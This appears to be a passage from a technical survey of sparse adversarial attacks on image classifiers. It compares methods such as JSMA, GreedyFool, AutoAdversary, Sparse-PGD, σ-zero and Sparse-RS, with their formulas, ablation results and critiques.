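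On handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, JSMA reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them changed slightly fewer (3.62%) but succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues describe the method as a search without backtracking, so a pair of pixels chosen early stays in the set even if later choices make it unnecessary. They also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in the attacked pictures than in the originals, so a program could detect these attacks even though they changed few pixels.

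Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction. Their L0 attack starts with every pixel available and repeatedly runs their L2 attack, which changes the picture to minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation, and f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, with a floor at zero. A larger constant c puts more weight on fooling the model than a smaller one does, at the expense of keeping the change small, so the L2 attack looks for the smallest c that succeeds. The L0 attack then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change δᵢ by the gradient gᵢ of f at the attacked picture. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example.

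Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler method of ranking pixels only by the size of their change led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. At an exact minimum, each change is proportional to the pixel's gradient (δᵢ = −c·gᵢ/2), so both rankings give the same order, except for pixels that have already reached black or white. Those pixels change less than this formula gives, so ranking by size underrates them, which may explain the result. As fewer pixels remain, each has to change more, so this happens more often.

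On handwritten digits, with target classes chosen at random, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average. In Carlini and Wagner's runs, JSMA needed 45 when it used derivatives of the network's probabilities and 56 when it used derivatives of the scores that are converted to those probabilities. Papernot and colleagues reported a lower average of 32, partly because they stopped each attempt at 14.5% of the pixels and averaged only the successes. JSMA could not run on ImageNet, because a 299 × 299 colour image has about 2³⁶ (nearly 70 billion) pairs of values to check at every step.

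### Sparse attacks with a linear model of the boundary

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) avoids the search over pairs. Finding the smallest L0 is computationally intractable in general, so it minimises L1 instead. SparseFool uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the pixel value with the largest weight. If this value reaches the end of its valid range before the picture reaches the boundary, SparseFool moves on to the value with the next largest weight. When the real boundary curves away, it computes a new flat approximation and continues.

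Keeping pixel values within the valid range matters much more for sparse attacks than for dense ones. Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that minimised L1 without this limit. It fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet picture by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were brighter than white or darker than black. After they clipped these values to the valid range, only 13% of the attacks still worked. SparseFool keeps values within the range throughout. Its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's on handwritten digits and 2.4 times sparser on CIFAR-10.

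None of these attacks accounts for how visible a change is at a given pixel. In the earlier example with four features, they would change only feature 1. If the attacker rules out that feature as too visible and allows no change larger than 1, changing feature 2 by 1 and feature 3 by 0.5 also works. This doubles the number of changed features but lowers the weighted distortion from 6.13 to 1.25.

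### GreedyFool's two stages

GreedyFool needs a distortion map, which gives every pixel a number ϱ between 0 and 1 that is higher where a change is easier to detect. Dong and colleagues convert it into a weight p:

- p = 1 for the 25% of pixels with the lowest ϱ
- p = 0 for the 30% with the highest ϱ
- p falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 for the pixels between them

The attack does not use the map directly because the map has low values only in small regions, and confining the changes to these regions would require changing many more pixels.

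In each iteration of the adding stage, the attack multiplies the gradient of the margin at the current picture by p and adds the k pixels with the largest products to the set. It then changes all the pixels in the set, including those it chose earlier, and limits each change to ε brightness levels. This repeats until the margin falls below zero. The weight p affects only the choice of pixels. The change to each chosen pixel depends on the gradient alone, whereas the best change in the four-feature example also depends on visibility.

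Unlike PGD, GreedyFool uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of using size with ε = 10, without the map or the reducing stage. The attack changed an average of 537 pixels with the full gradient and 1,149 with only the signs. The difference is negligible in a dense attack, which they attribute to the very large number of small effects that add up. An inaccurate direction matters more when the attack changes only a few hundred pixels.

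The reducing stage resets the pixel with the smallest change to its original value. It rescales the remaining changes to a series of sizes, from 1 up to ε, and runs the model on each version. If any version fools the model, the attack keeps the smallest one that does and moves on to the next pixel. Otherwise it restores the pixel's change and marks the pixel as necessary. Rescaling lets the other pixels compensate for the reset one and removes any overshoot.

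The attack retests the picture after each deletion, so a poor ranking can leave more pixels changed than necessary but cannot make the attack fail. AIEF's pruning had no such check, so the success of the pruned attack depended entirely on the learned weights. The size of a pixel's change is a rough score because it accumulates over all the iterations since the attack chose that pixel. Pixels chosen late therefore tend to have small changes and to be the first candidates for deletion, even if their gradients are large.

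### A learned map and a hand-made one

Dong and colleagues train the distortion map with a GAN. The generator receives a picture x and outputs the map ϱ. They then add random noise n of up to 8 brightness levels, scaled down wherever ϱ is high:

x′ = clip( x + (1 − ϱ) · n )

The second network, the discriminator, learns to tell original pictures from noisy ones. Its training also includes pictures with the full noise at every pixel, which makes the process more stable. The generator minimises

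−log D(x′) + λ|ϱ|

where D(x′) is the discriminator's estimate that x′ is an original. The first term alone would have a trivial solution, since a map of ones everywhere removes all the noise. The second term penalises high values, so the generator has to let noise through somewhere, and it does best to choose places where the discriminator misses it. In practice, these are mostly textured areas and the foreground, while smooth backgrounds stay protected.

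Training the generator uses neither the victim model nor any human judgments. The trained generator also seems to work across datasets. When Dong and colleagues applied a generator trained on ImageNet to the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the attack changed 6.01 pixels on average, compared with 5.98 for a generator trained on CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, had calculated a map, the σ-map, directly from each picture. For each colour value, they take the standard deviation of that value and its two immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically. With σ as the square root of the smaller result, the new value must have the form

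y = (1 + λσ)x, with λ between −κ and κ

A pixel's three colour channels share the same λ, so the pixel becomes brighter or darker without changing its colour much. Taking the smaller of the two deviations protects edges that are exactly horizontal or vertical. The picture does not vary along such an edge, so σ is zero and the pixel cannot change.

In an example from Croce and Hein, an attack without such limits made plainly visible changes to 0.04% of the pixels. With the σ-map, the attack changed 2.7% of them, but the changes were very hard to see. The restriction also lowered the success rate to between 50% and 70% on ordinary models.

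The σ-map sets how far each value may move, while GreedyFool's map influences which pixels the attack chooses and leaves the limit ε the same for all of them. Dong and colleagues objected that because the σ-map depends only on a pixel's immediate neighbours, it allows changes in areas that are smooth but not perfectly uniform. The square root makes this worse. A standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, gives a σ of 0.1, so with κ = 1 the value may change by up to 10%.

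A NeurIPS reviewer of *GreedyFool* (2020) pointed out that the main experiments showed the value of having a map but not of learning one with a GAN. In the supplement's direct comparison at ε = 10, replacing the learned map with the σ-map raised the median number of changed pixels from 222.5 to 301.5 and a detector's score from 54.0% to 57.2%. The learned map did better on both measures, although the 3.2-point difference in detector score is only about twice its standard error if each rate comes from 2,000 pictures.

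### What each part contributed

Dong and colleagues ran four versions of the attack against the classifier Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels. Every version fooled it on all the pictures. The last column shows how often a separate network correctly distinguished attacked pictures from originals. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower figure is better for the attacker.

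| Version | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537.10 | 188 | 75.65% |
| Adding and reducing | 426.77 | 161 | 75.35% |
| Adding with the map | 607.22 | 243.5 | 68.50% |
| Adding with the map, and reducing | 552.11 | 222.5 | 67.90% |

Without the map, the reducing stage removed 21% of the changed pixels and lowered the detector's accuracy by 0.3 points. With the map, it removed 9% of them and lowered the accuracy by 0.6 points. An accuracy near 70% on 2,000 test pictures has a standard error of about 1 point, so either drop could be due to chance.

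The map, by contrast, increased the number of changed pixels, by 13% without the reducing stage and by 29% with it, because the attack had to skip influential pixels in conspicuous places. But it also lowered the detector's accuracy by more than 7 points either way, removing over a quarter of the detector's advantage over guessing. The complete attack changed slightly more pixels than the adding stage alone but was harder to detect.

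The order of deletion may explain why pruning helped so little against the detector. The reducing stage tries removing the smallest changes first, and these probably contribute least to detection. The attack may then have to enlarge the remaining changes to compensate. Dong and colleagues did not report the L2 distance for the four versions, which would show whether pruning reduced the overall size of the perturbation or only the number of pixels changed.

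The adding stage's schedule also causes some of the redundancy. With ε = 10, it adds one pixel in the first iteration, two in the second, and so on, to save time. After 19 iterations the set contains 190 pixels, about the median for the version without the map, and 19 of them come from the last batch. If the first few of those 19 were enough to fool the model, the rest are surplus. The reducing stage lowered the median by 27 pixels, so much of its benefit may come from undoing the last batch. Adding one pixel at a time would show how many unnecessary pixels the greedy choice itself produces.

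### A machine as the judge

The detector in the table is SRNet, a network designed to find faint noise that hides a message in a picture. Dong and colleagues trained it separately for each attack, on 10,000 pictures. Its accuracy measures how easily a machine trained on examples of an attack can recognise it. They did not test whether people could see the changes. The distortion map also came from training against a network that detects noise, so the test favours the map more than a test with human viewers might.

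Dong and colleagues also used SRM, a detector that relies on the statistics of small noise patterns. It detected 99.4% of the pictures made by the basic iterative method when each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, which is too little to see. It detected only 74.4% of those made by SparseFool with no limit on the change per pixel, although they describe these changes as obvious to a human.

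The results for different limits show that the number of pixels predicts detection poorly. In the table, GreedyFool uses its map and both stages, and L2 is on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Limit ε | Median pixels changed | L2 distance | SRNet accuracy | SRM detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 2.66 | 94.02% | 61.54% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 | 67.90% | 54.00% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.36 | 59.78% | 54.32% |
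| 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 | 50.00% | 57.24% |

As the limit falls from 255 to 2.5, the attack changes over 40 times as many pixels, while SRNet's accuracy drops to the level of guessing. For this detector, L2 is a much better guide to detectability than L0. SRNet's accuracy of exactly 50% in the last row may mean that its training failed. Dong and colleagues found SRNet hard to train on faint noise and had to start from a version they had trained on stronger attacks. The result does not show that the changes are undetectable, because SRM scored higher in that row than in the two above.

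### How sparse GreedyFool is

GreedyFool needed about a third as many pixels as SparseFool, with a median of 27 versus 80.5 when pixels could take any value, and 222.5 versus 615 with ε = 10. SparseFool works out its direction in advance and changes each value once, whereas GreedyFool recomputes the gradient and adjusts all the chosen pixels in every iteration. Targeted attacks needed many more pixels. With 1,000 pixels free to take any value, GreedyFool reached the chosen class on 84.9% of pictures, compared with 64.2% for PGD₀, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that keeps a fixed number of the most useful pixels.

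The comparison left out some strong competitors. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that CornerSearch, another attack by Croce and Hein, did better than GreedyFool on CIFAR-10. CornerSearch tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, sorts these changes by their measured effect on the class scores, and then tests random combinations that favour the top of the list. Trying the colours takes 8,192 runs of the model for a 32 × 32 picture and would take 715,208 for a 299 × 299 one. The reviewer also objected to how Dong and colleagues set the limit for the σ-map version of PGD₀, which allowed it smaller changes than its competitors. In the test with a limit of 255, its largest change was only 114 levels.

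The NeurIPS meta-review of *GreedyFool* (2020) criticised its limited comparison with earlier L0 attacks and suggested that optimisation-based attacks could do better. Carlini and Wagner's results support that suggestion. Their untargeted L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels on Inception-v3. On the same type of network, with pixels free to take any value, GreedyFool changed an average of 62 with the map and 53 without it. The test pictures differed, so the gap may not be meaningful, but GreedyFool does not appear to change fewer pixels than the older attack. Its clearer advantage is speed, at about five seconds per picture.

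Transfer attacks work better when the image goes somewhat past the surrogate model's decision boundary, so Dong and colleagues skipped the reducing stage for these attacks and kept adding pixels until the wrong class led by a chosen amount. With DenseNet-161 as the surrogate, raising the required lead from 0 to 6 increased the average number of changed pixels from 48 to 127. The success rate rose from 17% to 32% on ResNet-50 and from 23% to 48% on VGG-16.

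### Removal by measured effect

GreedyFool's ranking by size cannot distinguish between pixels whose changes have all reached the limit, and it is useless if every change has the same size. This is the case for some spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up their inputs over time and send a 1 when the total reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The input often comes from a camera that records changes in brightness. Each value is 1 if the camera registered an event at that place and time and 0 if it did not, so an attacker can only flip values, and every flip is a change of the same size.

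*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack for such inputs, the sparse dynamic attack, which also adds changes and then removes some of them. It uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, of 10 values in the first iteration, 20 in the second, and so on. For each value i on the list, it runs the network with that value flipped and computes the finite difference

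FDᵢ = [ L(x with value i flipped) − L(x) ] / Δxᵢ

where L is the margin, with a floor at zero, and Δxᵢ is 1 or −1. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a flip is the largest change possible, so measuring its effect directly is more accurate. The attack flips every shortlisted value whose measured effect does not raise the margin, and repeats this until the network makes a mistake.

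The reducing stage sorts the flipped values by the size of their finite differences, starting with the smallest. It then uses a binary search to find how many values from the start of the list it can restore before the attack fails. For 458 flipped values, this takes about nine runs of the network, whereas testing each value separately would take 458.

The search is fast, but it depends more on the ranking than GreedyFool does. It keeps everything after the first value that it cannot restore, even if some later values are redundant. Each finite difference also comes from the iteration in which the attack added that value, so it may be out of date by the time removal starts. This attack's experiments do not test how reliable a removal score is under these conditions.

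The main test used CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, and a spiking version of ResNet-18. The attack succeeded on all 100 test recordings, and on 82 of them it flipped fewer than 800 (0.24%) of the 327,680 input values. The median was 303 flips, compared with 491 for SpikeFool, an adaptation of SparseFool. The next table shows how adding parts of the attack changed the result.

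| Version | Success with fewer than 800 flips | Mean flips | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by gradient | 72% | 678.90 | 450 |
| With finite differences | 75% | 567.82 | 389.5 |
| With the reducing stage as well | 78% | 521.26 | 351.5 |
| With an adapted gradient as well | 82% | 458.02 | 303 |

In a spiking network, a neuron's switch from 0 to 1 has no usable derivative, so the attacker has to substitute a smooth function. The adapted gradient in the last row uses a function fitted to the spread of the neurons' potentials.

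The reducing stage lowered the mean by 8% and added three successes in 100. Using finite differences to choose the initial values lowered the mean by 16%, so the measurements helped more with avoiding poor choices than with removing them later. Some removals may also correct for a loose rule in the adding stage, which accepts flips with no measured effect. Such flips can be common in a spiking network, because a small change in a neuron's input often leaves its output the same. No experiment ran the reducing stage with a random order or with gradients instead of finite differences, so it is unclear how much of the 8% depends on the measured ranking.

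## Learning a mask that switches perturbations off

GreedyFool ranks pixels by a score, changes the best ones and then tests which changes it can undo. An attack can instead make the choice of pixels part of the optimisation. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, wrote the change to each pixel as a size δ multiplied by a mask entry m, so that the attacked picture is

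x + δ · m (multiplied entry by entry)

A mask entry of 1 switches the corresponding change on, and 0 switches it off. The attack adjusts both the mask and the perturbation values to find a perturbation that fools the model with few changes.

The factorisation separates the number of changes from their size. An L1 penalty on the perturbation itself shrinks every change, including those needed for the attack. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a generator to output the sizes and the mask separately, and applies the L1 penalty to the mask so that it switches off some changes without shrinking the rest.

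### AutoAdversary's loss

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, borrowed their method from the pruning of neural networks, where a small added branch learns which parts of a network to remove. Their attack is white-box and targeted, and it minimises

L_adv( f(x + δ · m), target class ) + λ · (average of m)

L_adv is the cross-entropy, which falls as the victim model gives the target class a higher probability. Li and colleagues mask the three colour values of each pixel separately, so the mask for a 32 × 32 picture has 3,072 entries.

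A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so AutoAdversary starts with a soft one. A small network, the encoder, converts the current perturbation into one number h per colour value, and the mask entry is

m = sigmoid(α · h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αh))

On small images, α rises from 0.1 to 100 during the attack. A mask entry with h = 0.05 starts at 0.501 and ends at 0.993, while one with h = −0.05 ends at 0.007. If α were large from the start, the sigmoid would be almost flat at nearly every entry, and the encoder's random starting values would determine which pixels the attack changes.

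The penalty λ also changes during the attack:

λ = C + γ · (share of mask entries above 0.5)

C and γ are constants. λ is largest while most of the mask is on and falls towards C as more of the mask switches off, which shifts the optimization from removing changes to fooling the model.

### How λ trades success for sparsity

The example with four features shows the effect of λ. The model has a margin of 3.5, and one unit of change in each feature lowers it by 4, 3, 1 and 1. Every change is fixed at 0.6, so switching on each one lowers the margin by 2.4, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^margin). The table shows the mask with the lowest total loss for several values of λ.

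| λ | Features switched on | Remaining margin | Adversarial loss | Mask penalty | Model fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.9 | 0.14 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | −1.3 | 0.24 | 0.38 | yes |
| 2 | 1, 2 | −0.7 | 0.40 | 1.00 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.39 | 1.25 | no |
| 10 | none | 3.5 | 3.53 | 0 | no |

Raising the penalty weight λ to about 3.9 removes only overshoot. Above that, dropping feature 2 gives a lower total loss than keeping it, even though the attack then fails.

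An adaptive λ makes this failure less likely. Suppose C = 1, γ = 4, and the attack removes one feature at a time. With all four features on, λ is 5, and removing feature 4 lowers the penalty by 1.25 but raises the adversarial loss by only 0.10. With three on, λ is 4, and removing feature 3 also lowers the total loss. With two on, λ is 3, and removing feature 2 would lower the penalty by 0.75 but raise the adversarial loss by 0.98. The attack stops there and succeeds, whereas with a constant λ of 5 it would have removed feature 2 as well.

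### What a mask entry means

If every mask entry could move freely, the gradient of the total loss would be

∂(loss)/∂mᵢ = δᵢgᵢ + λ/N

where gᵢ is the gradient of the adversarial loss at the attacked picture and N the number of entries. The product δᵢgᵢ is negative when the change helps the attack. An entry therefore rises when its change lowers the adversarial loss at a rate above λ/N, and falls otherwise. AIEF's weights, which it trained on the image loss alone, mainly reflected how little a feature showed. A mask entry says whether a change has enough effect on the victim model to justify its place.

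Carlini and Wagner use the same product, δᵢgᵢ, to rank pixels in their L0 attack, although Li and colleagues present learning a mask as a way to avoid hand-made importance scores. The main difference is that a mask can switch a pixel's perturbation on or off at every step, while the L0 attack freezes pixels permanently.

A pixel with a zero in the mask may still be important. If two pixels have the same effect and the attack needs only one, the mask may drop either. The penalty λ/N is also the same for every pixel, however visible a change there would be. In the example, the mask keeps feature 1, the most visible of the four. Changing features 1 and 2 by 0.6 each gives a weighted distortion of 3.24, while the best change has a weighted distortion of only 1.

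### AutoAdversary's results

Li and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with the network VGG-19, and on 100 ImageNet pictures with Inception-v3. The table gives the results for changes of at most 8 brightness levels, except for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had no such limit.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Values changed | L2 | ImageNet success | Values changed | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
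| PGD₀ with a size limit | 73.9% | 1,200 | 1.08 | 50% | 11,989 | 2.96 |
| GreedyFool | 100% | 486 | 0.55 | 100% | 12,455 | 2.66 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 100% | 327 | 0.54 | 100% | 5,697 | 1.26 |
| AutoAdversary | 100% | 320 | 0.53 | 100% | 5,592 | 2.22 |

AutoAdversary changed 10.4% of the colour values on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet. With a limit of 16 levels, it needed to change only 131 values on CIFAR-10, again with 100% success.

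On ImageNet, AutoAdversary alters fewer values than GreedyFool (5,592 versus 12,455), but the table does not show which attack alters fewer pixels. GreedyFool selects whole pixels, each with three color values, so its changes could fall on as few as 4,152 pixels. AutoAdversary's changes could be spread over as many as 5,592 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has nearly the same counts because Li and colleagues ran it to match. Its largest change on ImageNet averaged 17 levels, about twice AutoAdversary's, but its L2 distance was 43% lower. AutoAdversary's mask chooses where to change the picture, but the attack hardly adjusts the sizes of the changes because its signed gradient steps push most of them to the limit. If all 5,592 values had moved by 8 levels, the L2 distance would have been 2.35, close to the measured 2.22.

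A further test on CIFAR-10 compared ways of choosing the values:

| Version | Success | Values changed | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 3,032 | 1.63 |
| Random selection | 23.4% | 983 | 0.95 |
| L1 penalty on the perturbation | 96.2% | 2,436 | 0.79 |
| Mask without the encoder | 91.8% | 463 | 0.64 |
| Mask with the encoder | 100% | 320 | 0.53 |

The random selection used three times as many values as the learned mask and succeeded less than a quarter as often, so the mask does find effective positions. AIEF's pruning experiment did not include this kind of control.

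The case for the encoder is weaker. Without it, Li and colleagues fed the perturbation directly into the sigmoid, which switches off every negative change, so the attack could only brighten values. Learning a separate number for each mask entry would also avoid this problem, but they did not test that. Later attacks do not use an encoder.

### Masks with a fixed number of ones

Fan and colleagues' earlier attack sets the number of changed values, k, in advance by requiring the mask to contain exactly k ones. It minimises the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus λ₁ times the adversarial loss, so raising λ₁ puts more weight on making the attack succeed.

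To make the mask binary, Fan and colleagues require it to lie both in a box, where every entry is between 0 and 1, and on a sphere centered on the point where every entry is ½. For a mask with two entries, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners. Only the corners lie on both, and their entries are all 0 or 1. The attack keeps one copy of the mask in the box and another on the sphere, and increases the penalty for disagreement until the copies match. It alternates between updating the mask and updating the perturbation sizes.

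With random target classes on CIFAR-10, the attack changed 539 values at an L2 distance of 0.44, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 603 at a distance of 0.81. Both always succeeded. On ImageNet, they changed 56,218 and 70,885 values respectively, each over a fifth of the total. Li and colleagues later got Carlini and Wagner's attack to succeed on every picture while changing less than a tenth as many values, so we can learn little about truly sparse attacks from the ImageNet comparison.

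Fan and colleagues also varied k. When fewer values changed, the changes were larger, so the L2 distance and the largest change both rose as L1 fell. In another version, they weighted each pixel by how visible a change there would be, based on how little the picture varies around it. This moved the largest changes away from plain backgrounds in an example picture, but they reported no measurements of the benefit.

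The method is hard to run at high resolution. Fan and colleagues report that it takes 1,139 seconds per ImageNet image, and Li and colleagues could not get the published code to converge on ImageNet.

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to maximise the model's error while limiting the sum of the mask to k and each change to ε brightness levels. At each step, the attack finds the mask that would increase the error most if the model were linear. This mask has ones at the k entries with the most useful gradients. The attack finds the best changes in the same way, which are all plus or minus ε, and then moves the current mask and changes part of the way towards the ones it found. Each result is an average of allowed points, so it stays within the limits. However, averaging masks can leave more than k entries above zero, even though their sum is at most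 k.

The table shows how often SAIF made Inception-v3 predict a randomly chosen target class by changing at most k colour values. A dash marks a combination that Imtiaz and colleagues did not test.

| Largest change | k = 100 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 levels | 56% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 100 levels | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
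| 10 levels | – | – | – | 14% | 45% | 90% | 100% |

Tightening either limit lowers the success rate, and an attacker can compensate for smaller changes by making more of them. Imtiaz and colleagues report that Fan and colleagues' attack failed at every limit they tried.

They also argue that SAIF identifies meaningful pixels, because its changes overlap more with the labelled object. They measure overlap by dividing the number of changed values inside the object's box by the size of the box plus the number of changes outside it. SAIF scored 0.126, and three other attacks scored at most 0.006. But even if every change is inside the box, the score is only the number of changes divided by the box's size, so an attack that stops after a few changes, as GreedyFool does, scores near zero wherever it places them.

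### Sparse-PGD

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives every pixel one freely adjustable number, shared by its three colour values. Each step applies the sigmoid to these numbers, sets the k largest results to 1 and the rest to 0, and runs the model on the image with the masked perturbation added. The method updates the perturbation sizes with signed gradient steps, as in PGD.

Picking the top k has no useful gradient, so the attack ignores that step when it computes how to adjust the mask. The numbers can then change without changing which k are largest. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, it restarts the mask at random.

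Sparse-PGD has two versions. One updates the perturbation sizes only at the k pixels the mask selects. The other updates them at every pixel, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a suitable perturbation. Neither version is better on every model.

When allowed to change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any value, both versions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. They reduced a robust model's accuracy from 92.4% to 9.9% and 15.1%, while SAIF reduced it to 38.5%. Zhong and Liu attribute SAIF's weakness to getting stuck at poor solutions.

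These changes are few but visible. The November 2025 version of *Sparse-PGD* also tests limiting how much each value can change. With changes confined to a small circle of 208 pixels, an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 9% when each value could change by up to 64 levels, but only to 47.2% when the limit was 8 levels.

### A price for visibility

A mask can also take account of where a change is visible. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Sparse-PGD's mask to protect photographs of faces. The perturbation is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning an image generator on the photographs to produce new pictures of the person shown. The generator's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent feature, and the perturbation disrupts the encoder by raising the variances.

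The mask always selects 5% of the pixels. Each update adds the direction that raises the variances most and subtracts λ times the direction that raises a visibility penalty. This penalty grows when selected pixels cluster in conspicuous regions. The region weights are 1 for the eyes, 0.9 for the nose and mouth, 0.8 for skin, 0.02 for hair and 0 for the background. Because the number of selected pixels is fixed, raising λ moves the changes to other pixels without reducing how many pixels change.

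A face recognition network then compared the generated faces with the real person. The similarity was 0.07 with the learned mask and 0.68 with a random 5% of pixels, so the protection depended heavily on which pixels were changed. The high image quality depends less on that choice. Changing every value by the permitted 0.05 gives a PSNR of 26 dB, and restricting the same changes to any 5% of pixels raises it to 39 dB. Yang and colleagues measured just over 41 dB.

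### σ-zero and a smooth count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, dropped the separate mask and replaced the count of changed values with a smooth function of the changes themselves:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The attack minimises the total count, divided by the number of values, plus an adversarial loss that is zero once the model is fooled, so it needs no λ. Until the model is fooled, the attack lowers both the margin and the count. Afterwards, only the count has a gradient.

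The smooth count does not produce zeros, so after each step the attack deletes every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model is fooled and falls otherwise. The attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and the first step has length 1. The first deletion therefore selects values by gradient size, removing those whose gradient is below 30% of the largest.

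On one robust CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. The median was 3,070 without the threshold and 32 with a fixed one, so adapting the threshold made little difference on this model. Cinà and colleagues kept the smooth count in every version they tested, so its contribution is unknown. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of a smooth count to whole pixels and groups of pixels, with control over the largest change.

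Cinà and colleagues found σ-zero stronger than Sparse-PGD in nearly all their tests. When the attacks could change 24 colour values per picture on one robust CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of pictures and Sparse-PGD on 66.4%. With 100 values on an ordinary ImageNet model, the rates were 99.7% and 95.4%.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) ranks Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed number of pixels, although it fails on most pictures against some models trained to resist it. On robust CIFAR-10 models from a public collection, σ-zero and PGD₀ failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many pictures as an ensemble of both Sparse-PGD versions and a random search. The unit of counting may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier tests. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, but Sparse-PGD selects whole pixels and can change all three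 values in a pixel while using only one pixel of its allowance. σ-zero also searches for the smallest number of changes, while Sparse-PGD uses its whole allowance to make the attack succeed.

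## How far gradient scores can be trusted: a 2026 test on pixel attacks

Most of the pixel attacks described so far use gradients to choose which pixels to change, and some also use them to choose which changes to undo. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Yan and Lau tested how accurate these choices are by changing or restoring individual pixels and comparing the measured effect on the margin with the effect the gradient predicted. On 11 of 17 models, the gradient ranked pixels to restore more accurately than pixels to change next. On two models, both rankings were worse than chance. Yan and Lau then designed an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), that uses the gradient only to propose changes and the model's actual output to decide whether to keep them.

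### A random search that beat gradient attacks

One reason to distrust gradients in sparse attacks is that an attack without them did better. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts by randomly setting each colour value of k random pixels to 0 or 1. At every step, it swaps some of these pixels for other random ones, runs the model, and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. It swaps fewer pixels as the attack proceeds. Allowed to change 50 of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of an ordinary VGG-16 classifier to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for PGD₀, which follows gradients.

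Random search can succeed because it doesn't need the very best pixels. For a linear model whose inputs are all 0 or 1, Croce and colleagues proved that the expected number of model runs needed to find k inputs among the m most useful of d is below

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With d = 50,176, k = 50 and m = 5,000 (about the top tenth), the limit is roughly 3,000 runs. Estimating the weight of every input separately would take about 50,000 runs.

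A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a gradient attack should do at least as well as a random search. If it does worse, the likely cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are of little use for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on this effect, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in some classifiers of voting data to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that masking does not stop an attacker who builds the perturbation on a substitute model.

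Sparse-PGD, the mask-learning attack, shows the same warning sign. Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, sAT, on Sparse-PGD's own adversarial examples. With 20 pixels to change, both versions of Sparse-PGD left its accuracy at about 75%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 36.2%. Zhong and Liu attribute Sparse-PGD's weaker result to the pixel limit. After each gradient step, the attack must cut the perturbation back to 20 pixels, which can move it far from the gradient's direction.

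They therefore combined the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the three attacks one after another, for up to 10,000 steps each, and each attack is tried only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.

### The add score and the drop score

GRS always has exactly k changed pixels, and each step swaps some of them for new ones. It therefore needs two predictions, which it takes from the gradient of the margin at the current attacked picture. Let x_ic be the original value of colour channel c at pixel i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g_ic the gradient entry for that value. The add score of an unchanged pixel is

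Φᵢ = Σ max( −g_ic · (1 − x_ic), g_ic · x_ic ), with the sum over the colour channels

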